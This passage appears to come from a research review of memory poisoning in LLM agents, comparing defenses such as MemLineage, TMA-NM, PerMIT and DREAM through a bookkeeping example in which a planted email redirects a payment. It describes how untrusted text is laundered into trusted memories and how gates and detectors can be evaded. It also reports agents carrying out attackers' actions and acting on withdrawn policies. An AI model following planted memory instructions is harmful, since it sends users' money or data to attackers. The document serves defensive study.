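Ouyang and Hou built MemLineage around a gate of this kind. Whoever writes an entry (the user, the agent or a tool) signs it digitally, so nobody can alter the entry or its label unnoticed. But like SMSR's keyed codes, signatures don't help when the agent itself writes a note based on a malicious web page. MemLineage therefore also links each new entry to its parents, the older entries in the model's context at the time.

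Each entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (arbitrary outside text), so a higher number means less trust. Each link from a parent p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1, which estimates how much p influenced c. The new entry's level is

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. One untrusted parent with a strong link is enough to make the new entry untrusted. The simplest version gives every recalled entry a weight of 1. Another asks a second model to estimate the weights.

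Before a sensitive action, the gate checks the source of each important detail, such as the payee. It can allow the action, block it, ask the user, or remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again. It can also replace a suspect value with one from a trusted source. For example, if the planted email led the assistant to propose paying 9902 but a trusted bill listed 4417, the gate could substitute 4417 and allow the payment.

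Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with signatures alone in three scripted attacks:

| Defense | Outsider writes an entry directly | Poisoned record arrives through an accepted channel | Agent's own summary carries the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Signatures only | blocked | succeeds | succeeds |
| MemLineage | blocked | blocked | blocked |

These tests used no language model, and each cell is one fixed scenario. They show that the mechanism works as designed but don't measure how often it would stop a real attack.

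The tests with live models are small. In one, the agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex then carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never did, with or without a defense. In six banking tasks with an agent set up to trust tool output, the attack succeeded every time without a defense and never with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six original tasks when the gate simply refused, and four when the gate replaced suspect values with trusted ones.

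### How untrusted text gains authority

The third attack in the table is an example of laundering, which turns untrusted text into an entry that appears trusted. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways this can happen:

- The agent summarises the text. The assistant reads the email about 9902 and writes a note that Tarn Paper uses that account. The note now looks like the assistant's own knowledge.
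- A trusted tool repeats the text. The accounting software returns a comment field that an outsider filled in, and the assistant treats the comment as coming from the software.
- Several untrusted sources agree. An email, an invoice and a web page all give 9902, although one person may have written all three.

The first kind is very common. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how several small and medium-sized models turn outside text into memories, using tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Between 95.8% and 100% of the resulting memories presented the outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or something similarly authoritative. For one small model, the rate was 99.0%, although only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded. A store can therefore be full of entries with more authority than they deserve even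 when few attacks succeed.

These models had instructions to write helpful memories but none to keep track of sources, so better instructions might lower the rate. But when Xu and colleagues asked two models to name the source in the memory's text and used no gate, attacks still succeeded in 97% and 100% of the invented test cases.

Singh demonstrated the second kind with a coding assistant whose memory discounted claims from the web. A false claim that the project had moved to another database failed when it came directly from a web page, but succeeded every time a trusted tool repeated it. The attack stopped working only when the claim kept its original low rating after passing through the tool. Singh left the hard part, tracking text through every tool, to future work.

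Laundering can also happen within one long conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the model, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex replace the earlier part with a model-written summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 such replacements in the two products, and in every case the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

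One test used Progent, a security tool that sets an agent's permissions based on the user's request. The user had said whom to pay, but a notice that the agent read gave a different account. When Progent worked from the summary, it allowed a payment to the account in the notice in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another. It never allowed this payment when it worked from the user's own words.

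Fei and colleagues fixed this by authenticating each message from the user as it arrives and keeping its exact wording. The agent still reads the summary, but only the authenticated messages determine its permissions. In 40 test runs under attack, none of the attacker's actions went through.

### Fixing an entry's authority when it is written

Louck's system, TMA-NM, applies the same idea to long-term memory. It records each entry's origin by the channel the text came through, never by what the text says. Messages from the user and output from authenticated tools can support a sensitive action, but text from outside can't.

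In Louck, anything derived from untrusted text inherits the untrusted label, however harmless the new wording is. The system can't track what happens inside most tools, so it treats a tool's output as untrusted if any input is untrusted. These rules cover summaries and tools that repeat their input. To deal with manufactured agreement, the system counts only confirmations from trusted, independent sources, with separate identities and administrators and no shared data supplier.

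When the agent proposes a sensitive action, the gate picks out the value that matters most, such as the payee's account, and goes through four steps:

1. If no untrusted memory supports the value, allow the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, allow the action.
3. If the user has just authorised this exact action, allow it.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The user's authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, and works only once. An attacker can't get approval for a small payment and then change the amount or the payee.

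In the bookkeeping example, the owner typed the account ending 4417 in March. In May an email gives an account ending 9902, and the assistant saves that number in a note, which inherits the email's untrusted label. In June the owner asks the assistant to pay Tarn Paper's invoice. The search ranks the planted note first, as before, and the reader model proposes paying 9902. The gate finds that the number came from untrusted text and that neither the accounting system nor the bank confirms it, so the payment needs the owner's authorisation. The attack fails if the owner notices the change and phones the supplier.

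Even if Tarn Paper really has changed banks, the owner has to confirm the new number unless two trusted sources already have it. That takes some effort, but the assistant can still recall the supplier's email.

Taken literally, the first step could make a routine payment need confirmation when the system recalls a genuine invoice that repeats 4417, since the invoice is an untrusted memory that supports 4417. In Louck's summary, the test is instead whether the value derives from untrusted text, which would avoid this problem because the owner had supplied the number first.

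### What the theorems prove

Louck presents three theorems about this design and checks them with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model of a system can reach. The model has room for three entries, allows at most two sessions and requires two confirmations.

- The first theorem says that laundering can defeat any gate that decides from an entry's text, or from derivation links that rewriting can break. The checker found the expected sequence, in which the attacker's text enters the store, the agent paraphrases it, and the paraphrase causes an action.
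- The second says that if the system doesn't record origins at writing, an untrusted entry can cause a sensitive action.
- The third says that with the full design this never happens. The checker found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

Real stores have far more than three entries, so to cover larger stores and longer histories, Louck uses an invariant, a condition that remains true after every step. The checker confirmed that every possible step in the small model preserves the invariant. Louck then argues by hand that the number of entries and sessions makes no difference.

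Much of this follows from the definitions. Louck defines a system as secure if no untrusted entry can authorise a sensitive action without two independent confirmations or the user's authorisation. The gate allows an action under exactly that condition, as Louck notes in the proof, so the third theorem mostly restates the definition. Similarly, the first theorem follows from a model in which the attacker can change texts and links but not origins, so gates that rely on texts and links fail. That theorem is also too broad as stated, because a gate that refuses every action reads nothing an attacker could exploit. The second theorem shows that this gate needs recorded origins, but not that every possible design does.

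The check is still useful because a designer can easily overlook an order of events that lets an entry escape its label, and the checker rules out any such order for the steps in the model. But the model assumes that every label is correct at the start, so the check can't show that real software would assign the right labels.

Fei and colleagues give a more informative argument for recording origins. Suppose a system sees only text. Let p(genuine) be the chance that it accepts a value from a genuine record, and p(forged) the chance that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

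p(genuine) − p(forged) ≤ D

where D measures how far the two kinds of text can be told apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). If an attacker copies the style of genuine records perfectly, D is 0, and a system that accepts 95% of the genuine ones will accept 95% of the forgeries. This puts a figure on the false-twin problem for any check that reads only text. It also explains why the stronger models in their tests often flagged planted instructions when writing summaries but rarely flagged planted account numbers. Genuine records seldom contain instructions to the model, but they are full of account numbers.

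*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) goes further than Louck in its proofs. A computer has checked their core for interactions of any length. In this design, a sensitive tool can receive only values that the user typed or that someone approved exactly as shown. The proofs treat every approved value as trusted, whether or not it is correct, so all the risk moves to the approval. Once the owner approves 9902 for the payment tool, the assistant can keep using that number with that tool, for any amount, whereas Louck's authorisation would have expired after one payment.

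### A result of zero, and the rivals it beat

Louck tested the design on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

| Defense | Direct attack | Attack after laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% |
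| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

With 192 trials for the direct attack and for each kind of laundering, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

The other defenses in the table are simplified rules that Louck wrote to represent types of defense, and their results depend heavily on those rules. The trust-score rule allows an action if any supporting entry looks harmless or if two entries agree, so an attacker who plants two matching entries will always succeed. Louck gives SuperLocalMemory as an example of a trust-score defense, although the trust scores in Bhardwaj's experiments measured how agents behaved.

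The rule for tracking within one session treats everything in long-term memory as clean, so it gives the same results as having no defense. It represents CaMeL and Fides, which protect an agent during a single session and were not built to protect a memory store.

The rule that checks derivation links stands in for MemLineage. It accepts an action if it finds no remaining link to an untrusted source, and Louck's laundering removes that link. But in Ouyang and Hou's own two-session test, the agent's summary of an outside document kept both its link and its untrusted label, and MemLineage blocked the action. The 47% figure therefore applies to a system that has already lost the record of where its notes came from.

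Ouyang and Hou report that MemLineage can also lose the record of an entry's origin. The agent may save a note without recording what it had read. Repeated rewriting can also weaken a link. Suppose a judge model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, that link no longer counts, and MemLineage treats an entry with no strong links as trusted. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parents, but it also blocks sensitive actions based on instructions that the user saved directly.

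The 68% therefore measures how often the models tried to carry out the attack under a rule that couldn't stop laundering, not how often any published defense fails. Louck's observation that each type of defense failed where the theorems predicted is also less impressive than it sounds, because most of those failures follow from how the rules were written.

Some of Louck's smaller tests are better evidence. In one, a real model scored entries for signs of malice, and Louck varied the model's strictness. The strictest setting that still allowed every legitimate action let 26% of laundered attacks through. Letting through fewer than 5% of these attacks meant allowing only a third of the legitimate actions. In another test, a stricter rule for derivation links refused every action whose history was unclear, including legitimate ones. This stopped laundering through summaries, but 74% of attacks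 through a trusted tool still succeeded.

Louck also tested TMA-NM on Mem0, whose model rewrites what it stores. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 50% of trials. With it, the attack failed in all 96 trials, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through. The labels survived the rewriting because the system kept them in its own record, outside the text that Mem0's model could change.

Louck reports that the design blocked no legitimate actions in the main benchmark, but that result covers only actions that two trusted sources had confirmed. Legitimate actions without such confirmation always had to wait for the user. Louck doesn't know how often two independent sources would be available in practice. A small company may have only its own accounting records to confirm a supplier's account, so its owner would have to approve most new payees.

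### When the labels are wrong

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. Xu and colleagues tested this with their own gate, which requires the user's confirmation for purchases and other risky actions. With correct labels, no attack succeeded. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they labelled 10% of risky actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% succeeded. Missing labels were safer, because the gate treats an unknown origin as untrusted. With 20% of the origins missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%.

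Louck tested attacks that take over the sources used to confirm values. Compromising one source wasn't enough to get a payment through. With two independent sources compromised, the attack succeeded 67% of the time, unless the gate required three confirmations. Two compromised sources that shared a provider also succeeded 67% of the time if the gate only counted sources, but never if it detected that they weren't independent.

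In these tests, the compromised source only confirmed a value that had come from somewhere else. If an attacker takes over the accounting system and makes it return 9902, the number arrives with a trusted label. No untrusted memory supports it, so the gate allows the payment at the first step without checking for a second source. Louck describes a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk and cites the two-source requirement as protection, but that requirement doesn't apply here. A developer could require two sources for every new payee, whatever the origin of the number, but the system would then have to ask the owner more often.

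Users can also cause text to be mislabeled. Fei and colleagues count anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own words. If the owner copies the false account number from an email into the chat, the number becomes trusted.

The gate must also identify which memory a value came from. This is easy when the proposed payment contains the same number as a stored note, but harder when the model assembles the value from fragments in several entries. Louck leaves that harder case to future work.

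### Distrust that spreads

If untrusted labels pass to everything derived from untrusted text, they can end up on most of the store. Suppose an assistant recalls ten entries whenever it writes a new note, and one untrusted entry among them is enough to make the note untrusted. If 5% of the store is untrusted and the ten are a random selection, the chance that a new note becomes untrusted is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

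Once 40% of the store is untrusted, the chance rises to 99%. Because recall isn't random, the labels would spread unevenly, probably fastest on subjects like suppliers, where much of the information comes from email. Eventually the label would distinguish very little, and the owner would have to approve nearly every payment.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) includes a rule that spreads labels even more widely. Once an agent reads outside email or recalls an untrusted entry, the whole session becomes untrusted. Everything the agent saves after that is also labeled untrusted, and the agent can't use tools that send data out. The rule works with any memory system and doesn't require working out what influenced what.

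*AgentKernel* (2026) calls labels for whole sessions "unusable", because one excerpt from a web page makes everything the agent saved in that session untrusted. It instead labels each entry based on the passages that support it. An attacker who writes text that obscures its sources might then get an entry a more trusted label than it deserves. The paper accepts this risk because a separate limit on what the agent can execute still applies. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) treats the choice between session and entry labels as an open research problem.

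Checking individual values blocks fewer actions than refusing every sensitive action while untrusted text is present. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches in 13 scripted actions where trusted and untrusted text appeared together, such as a genuine bill next to an attacker's note. The blanket refusal rule allowed none of them. MemLineage's check of individual values let nine go ahead, some after correction, and kept out all of the attacker's values. The other four presumably had no trusted value to fall back on, since MemLineage refuses the action in that case.

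### Protecting actions and protecting beliefs

Suppose the owner asks the assistant which account Tarn Paper's payments go to, instead of asking it to pay. The assistant recalls the planted note and answers "9902", and the owner types that number into the bank's website. The money goes to the attacker, and the gate has nothing to check because the assistant only answered a question.

Louck acknowledges this limit, reporting that false answers remained common under every defense tested, including TMA-NM. The system can show where an answer came from, which would help an owner who checks. But *ER-MIA* and Karunanidhi's experiment both measured answers, not actions, so a gate alone would not have prevented the losses in either.

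A false belief can also affect what an agent does without changing any value that the gate checks. If an attacker plants a memory that Tarn Paper has cancelled its invoice, the assistant may leave the invoice unpaid, and a gate that checks proposed actions will have nothing to check. If the planted memory gives a due date that is a month early, the assistant may pay the right account too early.

PerMIT partly protects the model's reasoning as well. The main model sees only a placeholder for untrusted memories until someone approves them. A separate model with no access to tools searches the untrusted text. Jiang and colleagues prove that the main model behaves the same in two runs, whatever the untrusted memories contain, if both runs have the same user input, random choices and timing, and the same content and decisions at the approval step. A planted memory can still mislead the model once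 someone has approved it.

The approval depends on what the owner believes. An owner who has to authorise a payment to 9902 might ask the assistant whether the number is right, and an assistant that can read the planted note may say yes. PerMIT's approval step shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, so the owner would at least see that the number came from an email.

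## What do the defences cost, and can a poisoned store be cleaned?

An assistant's defences process every message, although very few messages come from an attacker. A bookkeeping assistant might receive one planted email in a year and thousands of honest questions, so even a small loss of accuracy on those questions can cause many wrong answers.

*The Price of Safety* measured this cost with no attack under way. It used the first 150 messages of five LoCoMo conversations and 255 questions, and ran each setup three times. Mem0 recalled ten entries per question. The study tested simple versions of four defenses:

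- Sanitization blocks messages that match any of eight patterns typical of injection attacks.
- A provenance check blocks messages that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a language model whether each incoming message looks suspicious.
- A "reranker" asks the model whether to trust each recalled memory, and drops the ones it distrusts.

| Defense | What it removed | Change in accuracy | Added tokens |
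|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | nothing | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance check | nothing | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 0.4% of messages | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Reranker | 2.2% of recalled memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of recalled memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

No defense lowered accuracy detectably, but the first two rows are weak evidence because those defenses never blocked anything. LoCoMo doesn't record where a message came from, so the study treated every message as the user's own. A provenance check would lower accuracy far more in a store that gets its useful information by email, as trust weighting did in Karunanidhi's last test.

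The study doesn't count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. Anomaly detection blocked one message in each of three conversations, which changed the memories that Mem0 extracted from later messages. Differences between stores can change accuracy on their own. In one conversation, the setup with the provenance check blocked no messages but scored 9 points higher than the undefended one. The margins of error on the averages were 2.4 to 4.6 points, so the study could have missed a real loss of a point or two.

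An earlier version of the study reported a 4.4-point loss for the reranker. About two-thirds of that loss came from answering the questions with a different model from the one used in the undefended test.

The token overhead looks acceptable, but it depends on how often the assistant searches its memory. The reranker makes ten model calls per question, and the test had about one question for every three messages. If the assistant searched its memory for every message, the reranker's overhead could approach 9%. Heavier defences, such as SMSR, which generates five answers per question, would add more. False alarms can also do much more damage than they did in this test. One prompt-injection detector cited in the study cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5% when there was no attack.

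### What accuracy and attack success leave out

The reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two gave grounds for distrust. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, but dropping them turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only three cases. In the other 23, the remaining memories may have contained the answer, or the model may have been wrong anyway. If the reranker dropped a fact stored only once, such as Tarn Paper's account number, no other memory could supply it.

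The reranker evaluated each memory again at every recall, without access to the question or the message the memory came from. On average, it dropped each distrusted memory 2.4 times. *The Price of Safety* suggests giving it the question and the original message, but does not test this.

The attack success rate does not measure these losses. A memory that recalls nothing gets a perfect score because it never recalls a planted entry. TMA-NM, the strict defense based on origin, came close to this in *SAFE-Mem*'s comparison.

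### One attack on five memory systems

Memory systems also differ in how much damage they allow without added defences. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared A-mem, Graphiti, Mem0, Letta and Memora. Letta keeps some memories permanently in the model's context, and Memora links extracted facts to the original episodes.

The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Of these, 93 stay within one kind of work, 31 mix all four, and another 31 mix all four with about 50 earlier conversations already in the store. In the main tests, the attacker adds an instruction to one tool result in the first task. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks, and the benchmark measures how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

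The table shows the share of later tasks affected, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. In the tuned attack, another model rewrote the planted text to work better against each memory system. The last column shows how well each system answered questions about the earlier conversations.

| System | One kind of work, basic attack | One kind of work, tuned attack | Mixed work after a long history | Questions about the history answered |
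|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-mem | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 76.9% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 70.2% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% | 65.2% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 64.4% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 75.0% |

The ranking of the systems changed between settings. Letta was the most affected system in one setting and the only unaffected one in another, perhaps because its existing memories left the planted text little chance of reaching the permanent part of its memory. Graphiti was the most consistent performer, with the lowest rate under the tuned attack for all four models tested. But its lead depends on the measure, since the basic attack worked at least once in 24.7% of Graphiti's task sequences, compared with 14.5% of Mem0's.

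After a long history, the two systems that best remembered honest conversations, A-mem and Memora, were also the most vulnerable. Letta's vulnerability score of zero is less impressive given that it had the second-lowest score on the history questions. Graphiti had a better balance of recall and resistance to attack.

Under the basic attack, A-mem and Graphiti both stored the planted text in over 98% of runs. A-mem, which searches whole notes, recalled it in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti, which returns short facts about how things are related, recalled it in 33%. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to what each system returns. A system can therefore reduce the risk from planted instructions without giving up embeddings. Graphiti's design might not filter out a false account number, though, because that is already a short fact.

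The benchmark tested no defenses, so it can't show which one works best with which memory system. It does show that cleaning is difficult, because deleting only the original planted text would have left behind the copies and rewritten entries that appeared later. Under the tuned attack, 37 to 63% of the later tasks that recalled planted text recalled at least one of these.

### Finding everything that has to go

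To clean a store by deletion, someone must first identify the planted memories. *memorywire* reports a test with 30 of them that scores each cleaning method by

recovery = 2eu / (e + u) × r

where e is the share of planted memories removed, u the usefulness retained, and r the resistance to their reappearing. Doing nothing makes e zero and wiping the store makes u zero, so both score 0. A method that removed 90% of the planted memories, kept 60% of the store's usefulness and let nothing return would score 0.72.

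The best of seven methods deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted memories were false but plausible. Deleting by source requires recording where each entry came from from the start, and it would also remove Tarn Paper's genuine emails. *MemSecBench* (2026) accounts for this problem by specifying in its test cases which legitimate memories a repair must preserve.

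The next step is to find what the agent derived from the planted memory. Lin and colleagues describe a study of an agent that turned its past work into reusable skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, and removing everything derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it. The content of a deleted entry can also remain in an agent's current summary, plan or cached computation.

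Following derivation links may delete too much. A system called LinEra records every source the model could see when it wrote a memory, and deleting a source makes all its recorded descendants unreadable. Lin and colleagues report its results on ten LoCoMo conversations after users "forgot" 1% of the messages:

| How the model wrote memories | Derived memories lost | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
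| From whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| From four messages at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

If a random 1% of messages are forgotten, a memory with four sources has a 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% chance of losing at least one, which nearly matches the second row. Writing memories from small pieces of text therefore makes later cleaning much less destructive. It also gave a slightly better score before any deletion.

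### Withdrawn entries that still come back

Some systems mark an outdated entry as invalid but keep it for the record, so the search must take the mark into account. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this on Graphiti, Zep (which uses the same engine), Mem0, LangMem and cognee. The nine scenarios involved no attacker. Each had an old policy that allowed a harmful action, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a newer one that forbade it.

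When given the policy change as ordinary text, Mem0, LangMem and cognee stored both the old and new policies without recording that one had replaced the other. Zep recorded some of the changes but didn't show that record to the application. Graphiti showed it but still returned the withdrawn policy.

Mem0 did the same when the researchers wrote an expiry date directly into the old entry and turned off Mem0's default filter. With the filter on, Mem0 withheld the entry every time, so the paper's claim that no system enforces revocation by default is too broad.

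On Graphiti and the unfiltered Mem0, the search returned the withdrawn policy in all 81 combinations of scenario and reader model, and always ranked it above its replacement. These combinations amount to nine different searches per system, because the reader model doesn't affect the search. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked higher because their wording was more absolute.

Agents then took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. Telling them to ignore superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37%, because the application gave them the text of each policy without its date or status. Filtering out marked entries before recall lowered the rate to zero.

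For systems without usable marks, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares recalled entries and withholds the older of two that conflict. In tests that gave policy changes as ordinary text, the guard reduced harmful actions from 24 of 810 to none on unfiltered Mem0, but only from 364 to 315 on Zep. Across all the systems tested this way, it also withheld 22 of 132 current records.

Like any rule that favours newer text, this guard could help an attacker. It would probably withhold Tarn Paper's true account number, which dates from March, and keep a false one from May.

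Even a working filter can fail to prevent harm if an agent has already acted on a bad entry. In a further test on Graphiti, an agent acted on a withdrawn policy and saved its decision as a new entry, which the filter let through because it had no mark. When the researchers made sure the store kept this entry, later agents took the harmful action in 72 to 83% of cases. When Graphiti processed the decision in its usual way, it stored only 12% of these entries, and later agents took the harmful action in 8 to 13% of cases.

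### Weakening suspect entries

If the system deletes the wrong entry, the mistake is hard to reverse. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair method called DREAM, which lowers an entry's influence instead of deleting it. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the search multiplies the entry's cosine similarity to the question by w.

Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding v to get a shifted version v′. It then calculates

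R = cos(v′, v) + p + E

The first term measures how much the noise changed the embedding's direction. The second, p, is higher when v′ is closer to v than to the average of the whole store. The third, E, is another function of cos(v′, v). DREAM treats an entry as suspicious if its R is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the store's mean R. If the scores were normally distributed, about 21% of entries would fall below that threshold in any round, even in a clean store.

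A decaying entry's weight falls from w to w · e^(−λ), where

λ = λ₀ (1 + k·s)(1 − c)

Here s is the suspicion built up over several rounds, and c reflects how often an entry has contributed to successful tasks. With the paper's settings for a health-records agent (λ₀ = 0.4, k = 10), an entry with s = 0.2 and c = 0 keeps 30% of its weight after one round. The planted entry about Tarn Paper would then score 0.82 × 0.30 ≈ 0.25, below the true entry's 0.50.

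The results against two earlier attacks are strong. These are for GPT-5.4 mini:

| Attack and test | Attack success without / with DREAM | Accuracy without / with DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU health records | 100% / 2% | 71% / 85% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III health records | 100% / 0% | 55% / 62% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60% / 0% | 26% / 61% |
| MINJA, eICU health records | 91% / 2% | 70% / 77% |
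| MINJA, MIMIC-III health records | 63% / 0% | 44% / 49% |
| MINJA, general questions | 91% / 12% | 29% / 58% |

DREAM also used 38% fewer tokens than A-MemGuard on a batch of ten requests. But the accuracy figures come from stores under attack, where removing planted memories can improve answers, so they don't show how the method would affect accuracy in a clean store. The AgentPoison tests on eICU and general questions also used the settings that gave the best accuracy on those same tests. On the general questions, some other settings reduced accuracy to between 32% and 38%.

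It is also unclear why the noise test should reveal a false memory. Random noise affects all embeddings of the same length equally on average, whatever their text, so cos(v′, v) can only reflect differences in length. The remaining signal is the entry's position relative to the store's average. A false twin has nearly the same embedding as the original, so it should get nearly the same R.

The score c could separate them if the system knew which tasks had succeeded. But a payment to the wrong account may look like any other completed payment.

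Honest entries could lose weight too. Under the published rule, an entry regains weight only if its c is above 0.5, and c changes only when the search recalls the entry. A true account number that the owner rarely asks about could therefore lose weight and have little chance of regaining it. The paper's plots show honest entries staying near full weight, so the software may reduce weights less than the published rule would.

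Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the store is planted. DREAM relies on this assumption because it compares each entry with the store's average, which an attacker with enough planted memories could shift. The method kept attack success low with up to 64 planted memories, but the paper doesn't give the size of the store. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the noise test worked could try to write memories that pass it.

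### Going back to an earlier version

A system that keeps old versions of its store doesn't have to identify each planted memory to remove it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write. Rolling back makes an earlier snapshot active, and all later searches use only that version. The user can ask for a rollback in ordinary language, and the system searches short descriptions of past changes to find the right version.

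Restoring the whole store to a point before the poisoning removes the planted memory and every summary and note the agent derived from it. This doesn't require a record of which entries were derived from which, but the user must know roughly when the poisoning began. Some other products can roll back a single entry, which leaves the rest of the store unchanged, including any notes derived from the planted memory.

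Restoring an earlier version can remove many legitimate entries. If the false account number arrived on 1 May and the owner noticed on 1 June, going back to April would remove everything the assistant had learned in May. At ten new entries a day, the owner would lose about 310 entries to remove one planted memory and anything derived from it. Frequent snapshots let the owner choose a version from just before the attack, but restoring it still removes everything written since.

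Snapshots also take up space. If a system took one after each new entry, the snapshots of a store that grew to 10,000 entries would contain about 50 million entries in total, unless the system stored only the differences between them.

Rollback can also undo deliberate changes. If the owner deleted a former employee's details in May, restoring the April version would bring them back. Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored store to respect all deletions and access restrictions made since the snapshot. Su and colleagues do not try to reverse effects outside the memory, such as a payment the assistant has already sent.

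A system could lose less by returning to the last clean version and reprocessing only the honest messages that came later. Lin and colleagues describe a similar method for an agent's working state, but it requires steps that the software can repeat exactly, and a language model may not write the same memories twice. In one conversation in *The Price of Safety*, after anomaly detection blocked a single message, only 31% of the assistant's answers still matched the undefended run word for word. The owner might recover most of the memories from May, but not exactly as they were.
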